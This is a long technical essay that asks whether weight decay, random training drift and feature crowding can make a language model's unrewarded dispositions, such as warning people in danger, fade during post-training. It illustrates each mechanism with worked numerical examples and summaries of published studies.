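A second test used handwritten characters in 47 classes, with the labels reshuffled every 2,500 images. The images didn't change, so the network could keep its visual features and only had to relearn which label went with which class. Plain gradient descent with the same decay on every layer got 33.5% of the characters right. With a well-chosen fixed decay rate on the final layer alone it got 80.1%, and with FADE on that layer it got 80.7%. Forgetting the readout while keeping the features helped. When 24 of the classes kept their labels, uniform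 decay lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 69.4%.

These were small networks trained on data that kept changing, so forgetting had an obvious benefit. FADE also works much worse beyond the final layer. When Ramesh and colleagues applied it to every layer, accuracy on the reshuffled characters was only 53.5%, so developers could not simply apply it to a large language model.

### Shrinkage that cancels out

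A language model's weights can shrink a great deal without much effect on its behaviour, because its normalisation layers rescale the activity they receive to a standard size. Suppose the activity has two parts, 3 for danger and 4 for the schedule, and a layer scales their combined length (5, by Pythagoras) to 1. The layer outputs 0.6 and 0.8. If all the weights behind both parts halve, the activity becomes 1.5 and 2, but the output stays the same. If only the danger part halves, the output becomes 0.35 and 0.94. So decay weakens a feature at these layers only if the feature shrinks relative to the others, as we would expect when the reward maintains the others.

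In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained language models with heavy weight decay and then turned the decay off. Muon is a newer optimiser whose updates are roughly the same size however large the weights are. In the most striking run, a model with 1.4 billion weights trained for 28,000 steps, with decay during the first 44% of them. With their settings, anything in the weights that training did not renew would have halved about every 460 steps, shrinking to about a hundred-millionth of its original size by the end of that period.

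The weights as a whole shrank far less, because training kept adding to them. When the decay stopped, they were 12 to 16% of their overall size in a matching run without decay. The model's loss was 0.26 nats higher, so it gave the correct next token about 23% less probability on average. It then improved faster than the other model, overtook it 73% of the way through training, and finished with a loss 0.0275 nats lower, though its weights were still only 60 to 66% as large.

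The timing of the decay mattered as well as the amount of shrinkage. In models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion weights, decay during the first tenth of training improved the final loss. Decay for the same number of steps starting 60% of the way through shrank the weights by the same factor but made the final loss worse.

Arefin and colleagues traced much of the delayed benefit to the size of the updates relative to the weights. An update of a given size changes the direction of the weights more when the weights are small. To test this explanation, they kept the size of the weights constant in a 162-million-parameter model and copied the relative step sizes from the earlier runs. The step sizes from the run with early decay gave a loss about 0.022 nats lower than those from the run without it, similar to the 0.017-nat difference between the original runs. Most of the gain came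 from steps after the decay had ended.

This could make decay more dangerous to an unexercised disposition than the half-life suggests. Once decay has shrunk the weights, each new update changes their direction more, and normalisation doesn't cancel a change of direction. Interference could then do more damage, even after the decay stops. A disposition might look intact when the decay stops and suffer most of its loss later.

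Arefin and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, though, not whether any particular behaviour survived. The loss recovered because the models kept training on text similar to the test text. A disposition that no longer comes up in training would have no such chance to recover. They also ran most settings only once. With AdamW, early decay helped the 162-million-weight model but not the 405-million-weight one.

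### When a weak feature still wins

A much weaker feature can still decide a choice, because the choice depends on how strongly the model favours one option over the others. Suppose a feature gives a kind response a log-odds of 4 and nothing favours any alternative, so the model responds kindly 98% of the time. After one half-life the log-odds are 2 and the rate is 88%, and after three half-lives they are 0.5 and the rate is 62%. The rate never falls below 50%, because decay only moves the preference towards indifference. A model that always picked the most probable response would still respond kindly every time.

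In the courier example, the model can finish the schedule and stop instead of adding a warning. Suppose the log-odds of adding a warning are −3 when nobody is in danger, a rate of about 5%. The danger feature raises the log-odds by 2.15, which gives the 30% rate in the original example. If the reward maintains the habit of stopping and decay halves the danger feature's contribution, the rate falls to 13%. After another half-life it is 8%, and it continues to fall towards the 5% rate for cases where nobody is in danger.

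## The case that random drift carries unrewarded dispositions away

Unlike weight decay, sampling noise has no preferred direction, so it moves the weights slightly at random at each training step. Later gradients reverse moves that lower the reward, but they don't correct moves that leave the reward unchanged, so the next random move starts where the last one ended.

Another argument for fading is that a disposition like concern for others is complicated, so most possible changes to it would damage it, and a long enough series of random changes should break it.

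### How far a random walk goes

Suppose each training step raises or lowers the strength of a disposition by 1, with equal probability. The average change is zero, but the disposition still moves away from its starting point. The variances of independent changes add, so if each change has variance v, the total after n steps has variance nv and a typical size of √(nv). Here v is 1, so the disposition has typically moved by 10 after 100 steps and by 100 after 10,000 steps. A consistent push of 1 per step would have moved it by 100 and 10,000 over the same numbers of steps.

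Even a weak push therefore overtakes the noise in a long training run. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 0.05 per step, while a mild penalty on long answers lowers the disposition by 0.001 per step. After 100 steps, the noise has contributed about 0.5 and the penalty 0.1. The two are equal at 2,500 steps, and after 250,000 steps the penalty has contributed 250 and the noise about 25.

Drift also depends on the learning rate. If developers halve it and train for twice as many steps, the total effect of a consistent push stays the same, but the random movement falls by a factor of √2. The longer run therefore drifts less while teaching the model as much.

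### Two responses with the same reward

Suppose a model gives a kind response with probability p and a plain one otherwise, and both earn the same reward on average. A single logit z, the log-odds of the kind response, determines p. After each response, the algorithm calculates an advantage A, how much better the response scored than expected. With learning rate η, it then changes z by ηA(1 − p) if the response was kind and by −ηAp if it was plain.

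The advantage averages zero for both responses, so the average change in z is zero. But individual scores vary for other reasons, such as whether the schedule came out right, so A has some variance s². The variance of the change in z is

η²s² [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = η²s²p(1 − p).

If ηs is 0.1 and p starts at 0.5, a typical step changes the logit by 0.05. After 100 steps the logit has typically moved by about 0.5, which puts p near 0.38 or 0.62. After 1,600 steps the square-root rule gives a movement of 2. The actual movement is a little smaller because the steps shrink as p moves away from 0.5, so p might be around 0.15 or 0.85. Two runs that differ only in their random batches could therefore produce one model that is usually kind and another that rarely is.

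p drifts more slowly near 0 and 1. At p = 0.98, a typical step changes the logit by only 0.014, and a given change in the logit also has less effect on p, so the typical change in p is about 45 times smaller than at 0.5. In a very long run, p therefore spends most of its time near 0 or 1. A model that is almost always kind is fairly safe from this kind of noise, but a model that has almost stopped being kind recovers just as slowly.

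Larger batches reduce the noise. If each step averages 100 independent attempts of this kind, the typical change in the logit is ten times smaller, so the same drift takes 100 times as many steps.

### When chance turns into a push

In this example the average push is zero whatever the value of p, but that is not true of every choice. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a choice between several equally good responses and one bad one. It proves that two standard algorithms eventually settle on a single good response. One is REINFORCE, the simple kind of update used above, and the other is GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. Once a good response gets ahead by chance, training increases its lead. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE instead keeps the good responses in their original proportions.

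Suppose, for example, that a model can give a kind response or a plain response, which both solve the task and earn a reward of 1, or a third response that fails and earns 0. The exact reward gradient changes each response's logit by η times its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the probabilities are 25%, 25% and 50%, the average reward is 0.5 and the logits of both successful responses rise by 0.125η. If chance moves those two responses to 26% and 24%, their logits rise by 0.13η and 0.12η, so the gap between them widens even though they earn the same reward.

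If a kind response starts out less common than a plain one, its share of the correct responses will shrink even without bad luck. If the probabilities start at 15% kind, 35% plain and 50% wrong, the kind response gains 0.075η and the plain one 0.175η. If training follows the exact gradient, with no noise, until only 1% of responses are wrong, the kind response falls from 30% of the correct responses to about 7%.

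Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study the case where the alternatives start out equally likely in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. In their simple classifier, several tokens express the same answer in different styles, and the reward depends only on the answer. They prove that exact policy gradients keep the styles equally likely. Training on a teacher's correct answers can make them unequal if the teacher prefers some styles, and the resulting drift can even cause errors on an earlier task. But the result for reinforcement learning depends on an exact gradient and an equal start, and a disposition that shows up on 30% of occasions doesn't start out as likely as its alternative.

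Whether the courier's warning would become rarer depends on how the model decides to include it. If the model finishes the schedule and then decides whether to add a warning, wrong schedules aren't among the options in that decision, and the pushes toward and away from the warning cancel. But suppose it first chooses between thinking about everyone on the site, looking only at the dates, and a third approach that usually fails. If the first two work equally well, training will favour whichever of them is already more common.

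Some evidence of this comes from language models. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models that settle on a few solutions to a problem during reinforcement learning and neglect other valid ones. Dang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could keep improving a small Qwen model's success rate on single attempts at grade-school maths problems while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. The researchers studied ways of solving maths problems and did not test whether considerate approaches disappear in the same way.

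Random rewards test more directly whether noise averages out. In one condition of *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), every answer earns 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, whether or not it is correct. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) recounts striking gains from random rewards in Qwen's maths models, which an unbiased random walk should not produce. One of the two competing explanations it describes is that the models had already seen the test problems, and training reinforced memorised solutions.

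The other explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. If clipping explains the gains, even a reward that ignores warnings could favour whatever the model already tends to do. We can learn much less from the gains about unrewarded dispositions if they come from memorisation.

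### Dispositions that never come up

Sampling noise can change a weight only if some attempt produces a gradient for it. A run that contains only sorting algorithms never activates the danger feature, so a weight that reads only this feature changes only through weight decay, however long the run lasts.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point to an extreme case in which a network already fits every training example perfectly and ordinary training on small random batches does not change it, even if it does badly on new examples. Every example has a zero gradient, so the choice of batch makes no difference. Reinforcement learning on hard problems rarely reaches this state, because some attempts succeed and others fail. With GRPO, though, a group of attempts that all receive the same score produces no reward update, so drift comes from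 problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Weights that the disposition shares with the training tasks do receive noise. Even in Huang and colleagues' billion-weight model, the rare task's gradient hardly overlapped on average with that of ordinary text, but the overlap varied enough for individual batches to slightly improve or worsen performance on the rare task.

AdamW makes this worse for weights that receive only a trace of noise. Its steps don't shrink with the gradients, so such a weight drifts as far as one with large random gradients. The drift is about η√n after n steps. With a learning rate η of 0.0003, that is 0.03 after 10,000 steps, which is larger than the weight of 0.02 in the earlier examples. Weight decay eventually limits the drift to about √(η/2λ), or 0.04 if the decay coefficient λ is 0.1. So the weight's old value fades, as the half-life calculation predicts,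 but noise of a similar size replaces it. A learning rate a hundred times smaller would reduce the drift after 10,000 steps to 0.0003.

A disposition spread over many weights can survive a surprising amount of this noise. Suppose 1,000 weights of 0.02 each multiply one unit of activity, and the products add up to a warning signal of 20. If each weight drifts independently by 0.03, the changes mostly cancel and alter the signal by only about 0.95, or 5%. But if all the weights shift by 0.03 in the same direction, the signal changes by 30, enough to reverse it. A single update moves the weights together when the danger feature is active, because the gradient follows the pattern of activity coming into the layer. Activity unrelated to danger moves them in patterns that have little to do with the warning. Drift should therefore mostly affect dispositions that come up during training without affecting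 the reward.

### A slow pull towards flatter solutions

Random errors can also produce steady movement in one direction. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), Blanc, Gupta and colleagues trained small networks on correct answers, adding fresh random errors to the answers at every step. The networks first fit the correct answers almost perfectly. Then, much more slowly, they moved among equally good fits towards solutions whose outputs change less when the weights change slightly. One network, trained to fit a curve to a set of points, settled on a curve of length 5.2 without the added errors and a simpler one of length 4.3 with them.

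*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) develops the general mathematics of this effect. The equally good solutions can be pictured as the level floor of a valley. Noise keeps knocking the weights up the sides, and the gradient keeps bringing them back. If the valley is narrower at one end, the gradient also moves the weights slightly towards the wider end. This movement along the floor is proportional to η² per step, where η is the learning rate, so it takes roughly 1/η² steps to matter. Damian and colleagues show that training with noisy labels behaves as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

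A network with two weights shows how drift could affect an idle feature. Let *a* be the strength of the danger feature while the model works on the schedule, and let *b* be the weight that carries this feature into the schedule. The danger doesn't affect the correct dates, so the feature's contribution, *ab*, should be zero. If *b* = 0, this holds for any value of *a*, so the task doesn't reward keeping the danger feature strong.

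Noise in the score keeps pushing *b* away from zero. When *b* is not zero, the danger feature adds an error to the schedule, and the correction reduces *a* as well as *b*. If the loss is half the squared error, each step multiplies *a*² − *b*² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error including the noise. Since *b* stays small, *a* halves in about 1.4/(η²σ²) steps, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ = 1, that is about 14,000 steps for η = 0.01 and 1.4 million for η = 0.001. The warning weakens along with the feature, even if the weights that turn danger into a warning never change.

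If the schedule did depend on the danger, *ab* would have to keep some positive value, and the pull would stop once *a* and *b* were equal. If the danger feature were never active in training, there would be no pull, because the penalty depends only on how the network behaves on its training examples.

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that noise can remove whole units from a network. When the weights into and out of a unit are small, its gradients are small too, so the noise shrinks along with the weights. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. One increase and one decrease together leave 99% of the weight, so after 1,000 steps a typical run has kept less than 1% of it. The average over many runs stays the same because the weight grows very large in a few of them.

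Noise can remove even a useful unit if the unit's benefit is small enough. Chen and colleagues show that, in a network with a single unit, the unit collapses when the noise multiplied by the learning rate outweighs the signal in the training data. A slight reward for kindness might therefore not be enough to preserve it. In two image classifiers, Chen and colleagues also found units that had almost vanished and groups of units that had become near copies of one another. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units. If something similar happened in a language model, a unit for people in danger might merge with one for deadlines at risk, and the model would lose the distinction between them.

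We can't apply the threshold directly to language models. The image classifiers were trained with plain gradient descent at fairly high learning rates, while AdamW's steps stay about the same size even when the gradients shrink, which should weaken the collapse. Units with residual connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, must also meet stricter conditions before noise can trap them at zero, and language models use these connections throughout.

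### Changing codes and stable behaviour

Brains show a related kind of change, called representational drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, describe recordings from the piriform cortex, which processes smells. Over several days, the activity pattern for a given smell became less and less like the original, although identification of the smell stayed stable. The patterns for familiar smells changed more slowly.

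To explain this, they studied a network that reproduces its input through a larger hidden layer. If the weights into the hidden layer rotate the pattern there and the weights out of it rotate it back, the output doesn't change. All such rotations give equally good solutions, so sampling noise moves the network among them at random. The hidden-layer pattern for an input that appears half the time also drifts more slowly in this model, at about 46% of the rate of the others according to their formula for large networks.

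The drift in this network can be extremely slow. Its rate depends on the cube of the learning rate, because the weights have to fluctuate away from the equally good solutions before noise can move them from one solution to another. In one simulated setting, with ten input dimensions and a learning rate of 0.005, the formula for evenly distributed inputs implies that a pattern takes about 200 billion steps to turn by one radian, or 57 degrees. Without regularisation, the network could reproduce every input exactly, and the drift would stop.

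This kind of drift does not harm a skill in use, because training keeps the two sets of weights aligned, but an unexercised readout gets no such correction. For example, if scheduling work uses the danger feature, the feature could slowly turn while the scheduling readouts turn with it. If the weights that produce the warning stay fixed, they pick up only the part of the feature that still points in the old direction. A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the warning signal, 60 degrees leaves half, and 90 degrees leaves none. The model would still represent the danger, so a little training could reconnect the warning to it.

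If the danger feature never comes up in training, it should stay in place. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that sampling noise moves patterns only within the space used by inputs the network receives. Noise added to every weight could also move them outside that space, and connections in the brain have their own noise. An unused memory in the brain may therefore be more likely to drift than an unused disposition in a language model.

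### Repeated modification as a small pressure

Redwood Research has argued that repeatedly modifying an AI system acts like a small pressure towards misalignment. The geometry of random walks gives this some support. If the weights are at distance r from a target and a random change of length δ has no preferred direction, the average squared distance afterwards is r² + δ². Unbiased changes therefore tend to carry the weights away from a small target, but also from any other fixed point, including one that stands for cruelty. The resulting dispositions are therefore more likely to be muddled than malicious.

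A complex disposition could break faster than a simple one. Suppose it needs 20 components, and each has a 1% chance of breaking every 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the chance that all 20 still work is only 13%, compared with 90% for a disposition that needs a single component. If kindness is like this, and a broken version would be useful to humans only by luck, even a little damage per step could be serious.

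But neural networks usually store things in a way that tolerates small errors. As in the case of the 1,000 weights, many small independent errors can leave the total almost unchanged. The argument also works only if the model starts close to the target and the target is small. As with interference, that may be true of an exact kind of care but not of a crude reluctance to let people get hurt.

A weak correction is also enough to limit drift. If each step undoes just 1% of the accumulated deviation, the typical deviation never exceeds about seven times the noise from a single step, however long the run. A KL penalty can provide this correction for behaviour that comes up in training, and so can a small amount of training on kindness. Developers can also test each version of a model and discard those that have changed for the worse, but this only catches drift in the behaviours they test.

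## The case that new features crowd out old ones

A network that learns a new skill has to represent whatever the skill depends on, such as which jobs on a building site must wait for others. Each layer has a limited number of dimensions, so the features that training uses may take room from those it doesn't. An old disposition could then fade even without weight decay or noise, because the network no longer clearly represents what the disposition responds to.

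### How features share a layer

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of numbers into a layer with fewer dimensions than the list had numbers, then recover the list. Each number represented the strength of one feature, and the loss weighted errors on each feature by that feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often active gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

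Overlap causes errors because activity in one feature looks like a little activity in the others. The networks could filter out some of these errors with a final step that turns negative numbers into zero. If two features point in roughly opposite directions, activity in one gives a negative reading for the other, which this step sets to zero. The overlap then causes errors only when both features are active at once.

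The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature, as +1, or store both, as +1 and −1. Suppose the first feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the second, and that missing the first adds 1 to the loss while missing the second adds I. If the network stores only the first, the loss is I whenever the second is active. If it stores both, there is no loss when only one is active, but when both are active they cancel out and the loss is 1 + I. This happens on a fraction p of the inputs where the second feature is active, so storing both is better if p(1 + I) is less than I. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first (I = 0.1), p has to be below about 9%.

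How often the second feature is active makes no difference here, because both choices add to the loss only when it is active. If it is never active, the loss is the same whether the network stores it or removes it.

### Measuring a feature's share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. If φᵢ is the vector that represents feature i in a layer, the feature's capacity is

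Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is a fraction whose numerator is the square of the feature's squared length and whose denominator is the sum of its squared inner products with all the features, including itself. A feature at right angles to every other feature has a capacity of 1, and the capacity falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. If all features vary independently and by the same amount, the capacity is also the share of the variation in a feature's reading that comes from the feature itself. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

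Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to divide this capacity in a small network whose correct output is a sum of squared features, each multiplied by its importance. The network should give a feature more capacity until any further increase would reduce the loss less than giving the same amount to another feature. This rule produces two cut-offs for importance. A feature that is active one time in 21, always at the same strength, should get a whole dimension if its importance exceeds a threshold λ, which is higher when capacity is scarcer. It should get no capacity if its importance is below λ/10, and part of a dimension if its importance is in between.

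A feature with zero importance gets nothing under this rule, but the reason depends on whether it is ever active. If it is active, it adds an error to the output, so training shrinks it. If it is never active, it doesn't affect the loss, so training leaves it alone. Training shrinks the active feature partly because this network adds everything it stores to its output. A language model, by contrast, can represent that a courier is in danger without letting this affect the schedule.

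### How an idle feature loses room

A feature that training doesn't change can still lose capacity if other features move. For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions has three features of length 1, for danger, dates and crews, at 120 degrees to one another. Each feature has an inner product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Suppose training stops including anyone in danger. Dates and crews often come up together, and when they do, each reads as only 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Training can correct this by turning the two features until they are at right angles. If each turns 15 degrees away from danger, both end up at 135 degrees to it. Each one's inner product with danger is then about −0.71, which squares to 1/2. Danger's own vector hasn't moved, but its capacity has fallen to 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

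Danger loses room even though the other features turn away from it, because they turn towards the opposite direction, and a feature opposite to danger can cancel it as completely as an identical one can produce a false reading of it. Danger still reads as 1 when it is active alone. When dates is also active, as it would be in the courier example, danger now reads as 0.29 instead of 0.5. No linear readout can do better than the new capacity of 1/2, because dates and crews now interfere equally in every direction.

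Deleting the danger feature in this example wouldn't improve training performance, since an idle feature doesn't interfere with anything. But nothing in training keeps other features from using the same space. The danger feature degrades when other features overlap with it, and the damage only appears when danger comes up again.

Elhage and colleagues found something that looks more like deletion when they started from the pentagon and made one of the five features rarer. In the best arrangements, the other four features moved closer to the rare one. Once it was rare enough, they formed two pairs of opposites and it shrank to zero. The network still had to report the rare feature correctly, including when it was absent. With four features pointing up, down, left and right, any fifth direction lies within 45 degrees of one of them, so a fifth feature of length 1 would give a false reading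 of at least 0.71 whenever that neighbour was active. Removing the fifth feature prevents these false readings.

A language model might therefore lose an idle danger feature if false alarms reduce its reward, for instance because they add pointless warnings to schedules and the checker penalises length. If the checker ignores warnings, this pressure is absent. Elhage and colleagues also compared networks trained separately at different levels of rarity. Their experiment shows the best arrangement for a rare feature, but a network that has already stored the feature might never reach it.

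### Turning and fading

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to describe forgetting in networks that learn one task after another. Learning a new task can rotate an old feature's vector, which changes its direction, or scale it, which changes its length.

Rotating a feature reduces its capacity when it increases the overlap with other features, and scaling can do so when it shortens a feature that overlaps with others. In the triangle, halving the length of danger would reduce its capacity from 2/3 to 1/3. Lengthening the other two would also reduce it. Later layers can't recover the lost capacity because the overlap has mixed the feature's signal with others.

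A feature can also keep all its capacity and still stop working if its direction or length changes while the readout stays the same. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and retraining the readout can usually repair it. For a disposition, this corresponds to a feature that is still present but no longer expressed.

To see when each change occurs, Masip and colleagues analysed a network that stores features in one layer and reads out an answer with a vector w. When it trains on a new task, the average change in an old feature's vector is

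Δφᵢ = −η E[e fᵢ] w

where fᵢ is how active the feature is, e is the predicted answer minus the correct one, and E is an average over the training examples. This is the inner-product rule for a single feature. The best case for an old feature is never to be active in the new task, since only weight decay can then change its vector.

When a feature is active during training on a new task, its vector changes along the direction that the task reads. Suppose the danger feature's vector is (1, 1), the new task reads the direction (1, 0), and danger is irrelevant to the answer. Whenever the feature is active, its first component adds an error. If the readout stays fixed, training removes this error by changing the vector to (0, 1), which shortens it from 1.41 to 1. Training with a second readout along (0, 1) would reduce the vector to zero. In a layer with many dimensions, a useless feature can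 persist in the directions that no readout uses, but each additional readout leaves fewer such directions.

The analysis suggests that an old feature should change most when the new task requires it to have the opposite effect. Masip and colleagues tested this with networks that stored 80 features in 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in turn, with five readouts per task. When the tasks shared no features, the networks forgot almost nothing. The table shows the share of earlier performance the networks lost when every feature was active in every task.

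| What the old features did in the new task | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| Had the same effect as before | 21% |
| Had the opposite effect | 33% |
| Had no bearing on the answer | 36% |

The features that did nothing useful lost the most capacity, by a small margin. Nothing in training maintained their capacity, so they lost it through both overlap and fading. The loss was greater with more readouts.

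Almost all of the loss in the first row comes from misalignment. When the new task used the features the same way as before, it made their vectors about 44% longer, and the old readouts decoded the stronger signals incorrectly. A newly trained readout recovered nearly all the lost performance. When the features had the opposite effect in the new task, they also grew, but even a new readout left 16% of the performance missing. Training had rearranged the features so that their overlaps no longer cancelled as the old task required.

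These results suggest that a feature that keeps activating without helping is at greater risk than one that never activates. The prediction in the first section was that crowding would act most freely on idle features. New features can move freely into an idle feature's space, but training doesn't specifically push them there. When an active feature disturbs the answer, training pushes directly on that feature.

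However, the test with separate features would miss some of the crowding in the triangle example. Masip and colleagues kept the tasks separate by setting all the other tasks' features to zero in each task's data, so no new feature was active when they retested an old task. Even a new feature that overlapped heavily with an old one would have done no harm in that test. In the courier example, the scheduling features are active when the danger comes up, so overlap matters.

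Adding more layers increased forgetting. With shared features, deep networks lost nearly all their old features' capacity. With separate features, they lost little capacity but still forgot, apparently because the vectors changed length and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly. Masip and colleagues suggest that fading is more likely than rotation in a deep network because any single layer can weaken a feature, while many layers have to stay coordinated to keep its direction. If each of six layers passes on 90% of a feature's strength, 53% remains after the last. Large language models have dozens of layers, but they also have residual connections, whereas the extra layers in this experiment were a simple linear chain.

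### Fading in an image classifier

Masip and colleagues then looked for these changes in a vision transformer, an image classifier built much like a language model. It learned to tell dogs from trucks, then cats from cars, and so on through five pairs, with a separate output layer for each pair. They used a crosscoder to track the five most important features from each pair. A crosscoder describes several versions of a network with a single list of features and gives each feature its own vector in each version.

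Accuracy on each earlier pair fell as the network learned new ones. The features overlapped about as much as before, but most of their vectors got shorter. The training used no weight decay, so that didn't cause the fading. Disuse in the strict sense didn't cause it either, because all the tracked features remained active on the later images. Many of them seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass. Asphalt might help to separate trucks from dogs, but it still appears behind other things, where it no longer helps.

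To find out how much of the loss came from misalignment, Masip and colleagues built new output layers that pointed at the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first pair, which shared features with the second, but hardly helped with the others. They concluded that fading caused most of the forgetting. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023), by contrast, attributes large parts of the lost accuracy to misalignment. It followed a small convolutional network through ten image tasks and retrained the readout at every stage. Whether a network has lost the old information or just stopped reading it properly seems to depend on the network and the tasks.

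How much the features fade also depends on the output layer. When the vision transformer used one output layer for all ten classes, the features faded less and overlapped more. This may be the closer comparison, since a language model uses a single output layer too. With a shared output layer, training on the new classes also pushes against old features, because it treats every old class as a wrong answer. Under the usual loss for classifiers and for imitating text, this push is proportional to the probability that the network gives the old answer. A language model that learns to copy example code gives almost no probability to a warning about a roof, so training hardly pushes against the warning.

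Crosscoders only approximate a network's features, and the network studied was a small six-layer classifier. Its earlier layers gained capacity while the last layer lost it. If language models behave similarly, a model's early layers might still detect danger even as the features nearer the output fade.

### When old features keep new ones out

Old features can also prevent new ones from forming. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) calls this an information saturation bottleneck. Once a network has a feature, a similar one that supplies the same information would barely reduce the remaining error, so the gradient towards learning it is weak.

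The simplest case has two possible features and a mixture of four tasks, two of which need the first feature and two the second. No linear classifier can get every example in the mixture right, and the best one needs only one of the features. A network that tends towards sparse solutions therefore learns just that feature. Retraining its readout can't make it solve the two tasks that need the other feature, even though those tasks were in its training data.

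They also discuss image tests with an easy but misleading cue that matched the right answer 99% of the time. In one test, a network trained on such images and then given a new readout for balanced images reached 81% accuracy, compared with 90% for a network trained directly on balanced images. The first network seems to have learned the harder features less well because the easy cue already gave the right answer for most images.

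The bottleneck concerns features that a network fails to acquire, so it is not evidence that training erases old ones. It mostly helps old features persist, because a pretrained model already has features for danger, blame, urgency and much else, and if a new task needs one of these, there is little pressure to build a rival. But the bottleneck also makes lost features harder to recover. If the danger feature faded and training then taught the model a cruder cue, such as the word "roof", the model could use that cue to get most of the reward for warning people, leaving little gradient to rebuild the original feature. Yang and colleagues say that fine-tuning on limited data can hardly recover features that a network has missed.

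### Is room scarce in a large model?

Two dimensions fill up quickly, but a language model's layers have thousands. If a layer with 4,000 dimensions holds 100,000 features of unit length in random directions, the squared inner product between two of them averages 1/4,000. A typical feature's squared inner products with all the others then add up to about 25, which gives it a capacity of 1/26, or about 4%.

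The layer can still represent danger clearly because few features are active at once. If 50 others are active at full strength, they disturb the reading of danger by about √(50/4,000), or 11% of its full strength. The layer is full in the sense that its capacities can't add up to much more.

If training adds 1,000 features in random directions, the overlaps add up to 25.25 and the danger feature's capacity falls by about 1% of its previous value. Halving that capacity would take 104,000 new features. Widening the network also helps reduce overlap. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) used the capacity measure on a small logic task and reports that features overlapped less when its method added neurons without adding weights.

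A new feature does far more damage if it resembles an old one. A new feature at 60 degrees to the danger feature has an inner product of 1/2 with it and adds 1/4 to the overlaps, as much as 1,000 random features. Training on scheduling tasks might produce such a feature, for example one for deadlines at risk. Strengthening an existing similar feature can have the same effect: if one at 60 degrees doubles in length, its contribution rises from 1/4 to 1. So the number of new features matters less than whether training creates or strengthens features close to the disposition.

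The triangle also exaggerates how much active features gain from an idle feature's space. In two dimensions, dates and crews could move apart only by turning towards the direction opposite to danger. In 4,000 dimensions, they can separate in thousands of ways, few of which bring them much closer to danger's line.

### How many features does reinforcement learning add?

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) directly compares features before and after post-training. The team took two Qwen base models, with 4 and 7 billion weights, and trained one copy of each by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning on the same data. They used crosscoders to match the features of each trained copy with those of its base model. For each feature, they divided the size of its vector in the trained model by the sum of its vector sizes in the two models.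 The result is 0 if only the base model has the feature, 1 if only the trained model has it, and 0.5 if both have it at the same strength.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards scores of 0 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features and then stabilised. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes and largely kept the base model's features, but the changes continued throughout training.

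The test scores fit this pattern. The larger base model answered 77.6% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. A copy trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 30.1%, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.1%, although both had improved greatly at maths.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that help the reinforcement-learning model succeed where the base model fails, and found a small set that mattered across many kinds of task. Switching these features off made the trained model worse, and amplifying them made the base model better. Reinforcement learning therefore works partly by strengthening features the base model already has. Strengthening a feature takes less new capacity than building one from nothing, but it can still reduce the capacity of nearby features, as the example with the doubled neighbour shows.

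This is fairly strong evidence against large-scale crowding in runs like these, but it is weaker evidence about any single disposition. The score compares only the lengths of two vectors, so it can reveal fading but not the kind of turning that made room in the triangle. A feature that had turned a long way without changing length would still score 0.5. A crosscoder also has a limited number of features and is best at reconstructing activity that is common in its training text, so it could miss a feature that becomes active only when someone is about to get hurt. The changes were still going on at the end, so a much longer run might add more features than these did.

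### Would value-laden features matter for code and mathematics?

A feature's importance in post-training is how much the reward would fall without it. A feature for a person's distress probably has no importance when the training tasks are algebra and sorting algorithms. It is also almost never active on those tasks, so the main risk to it comes from nearby features that training creates or strengthens.

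In longer tasks, the model has to read text that involves people, such as bug reports, complaints and notes about who will be where. Features that describe people could then raise the reward. For example, a model that recognises that a customer is upset about a late delivery may work out sooner which part of the program is broken. Training would then favour keeping the capacity these features use.

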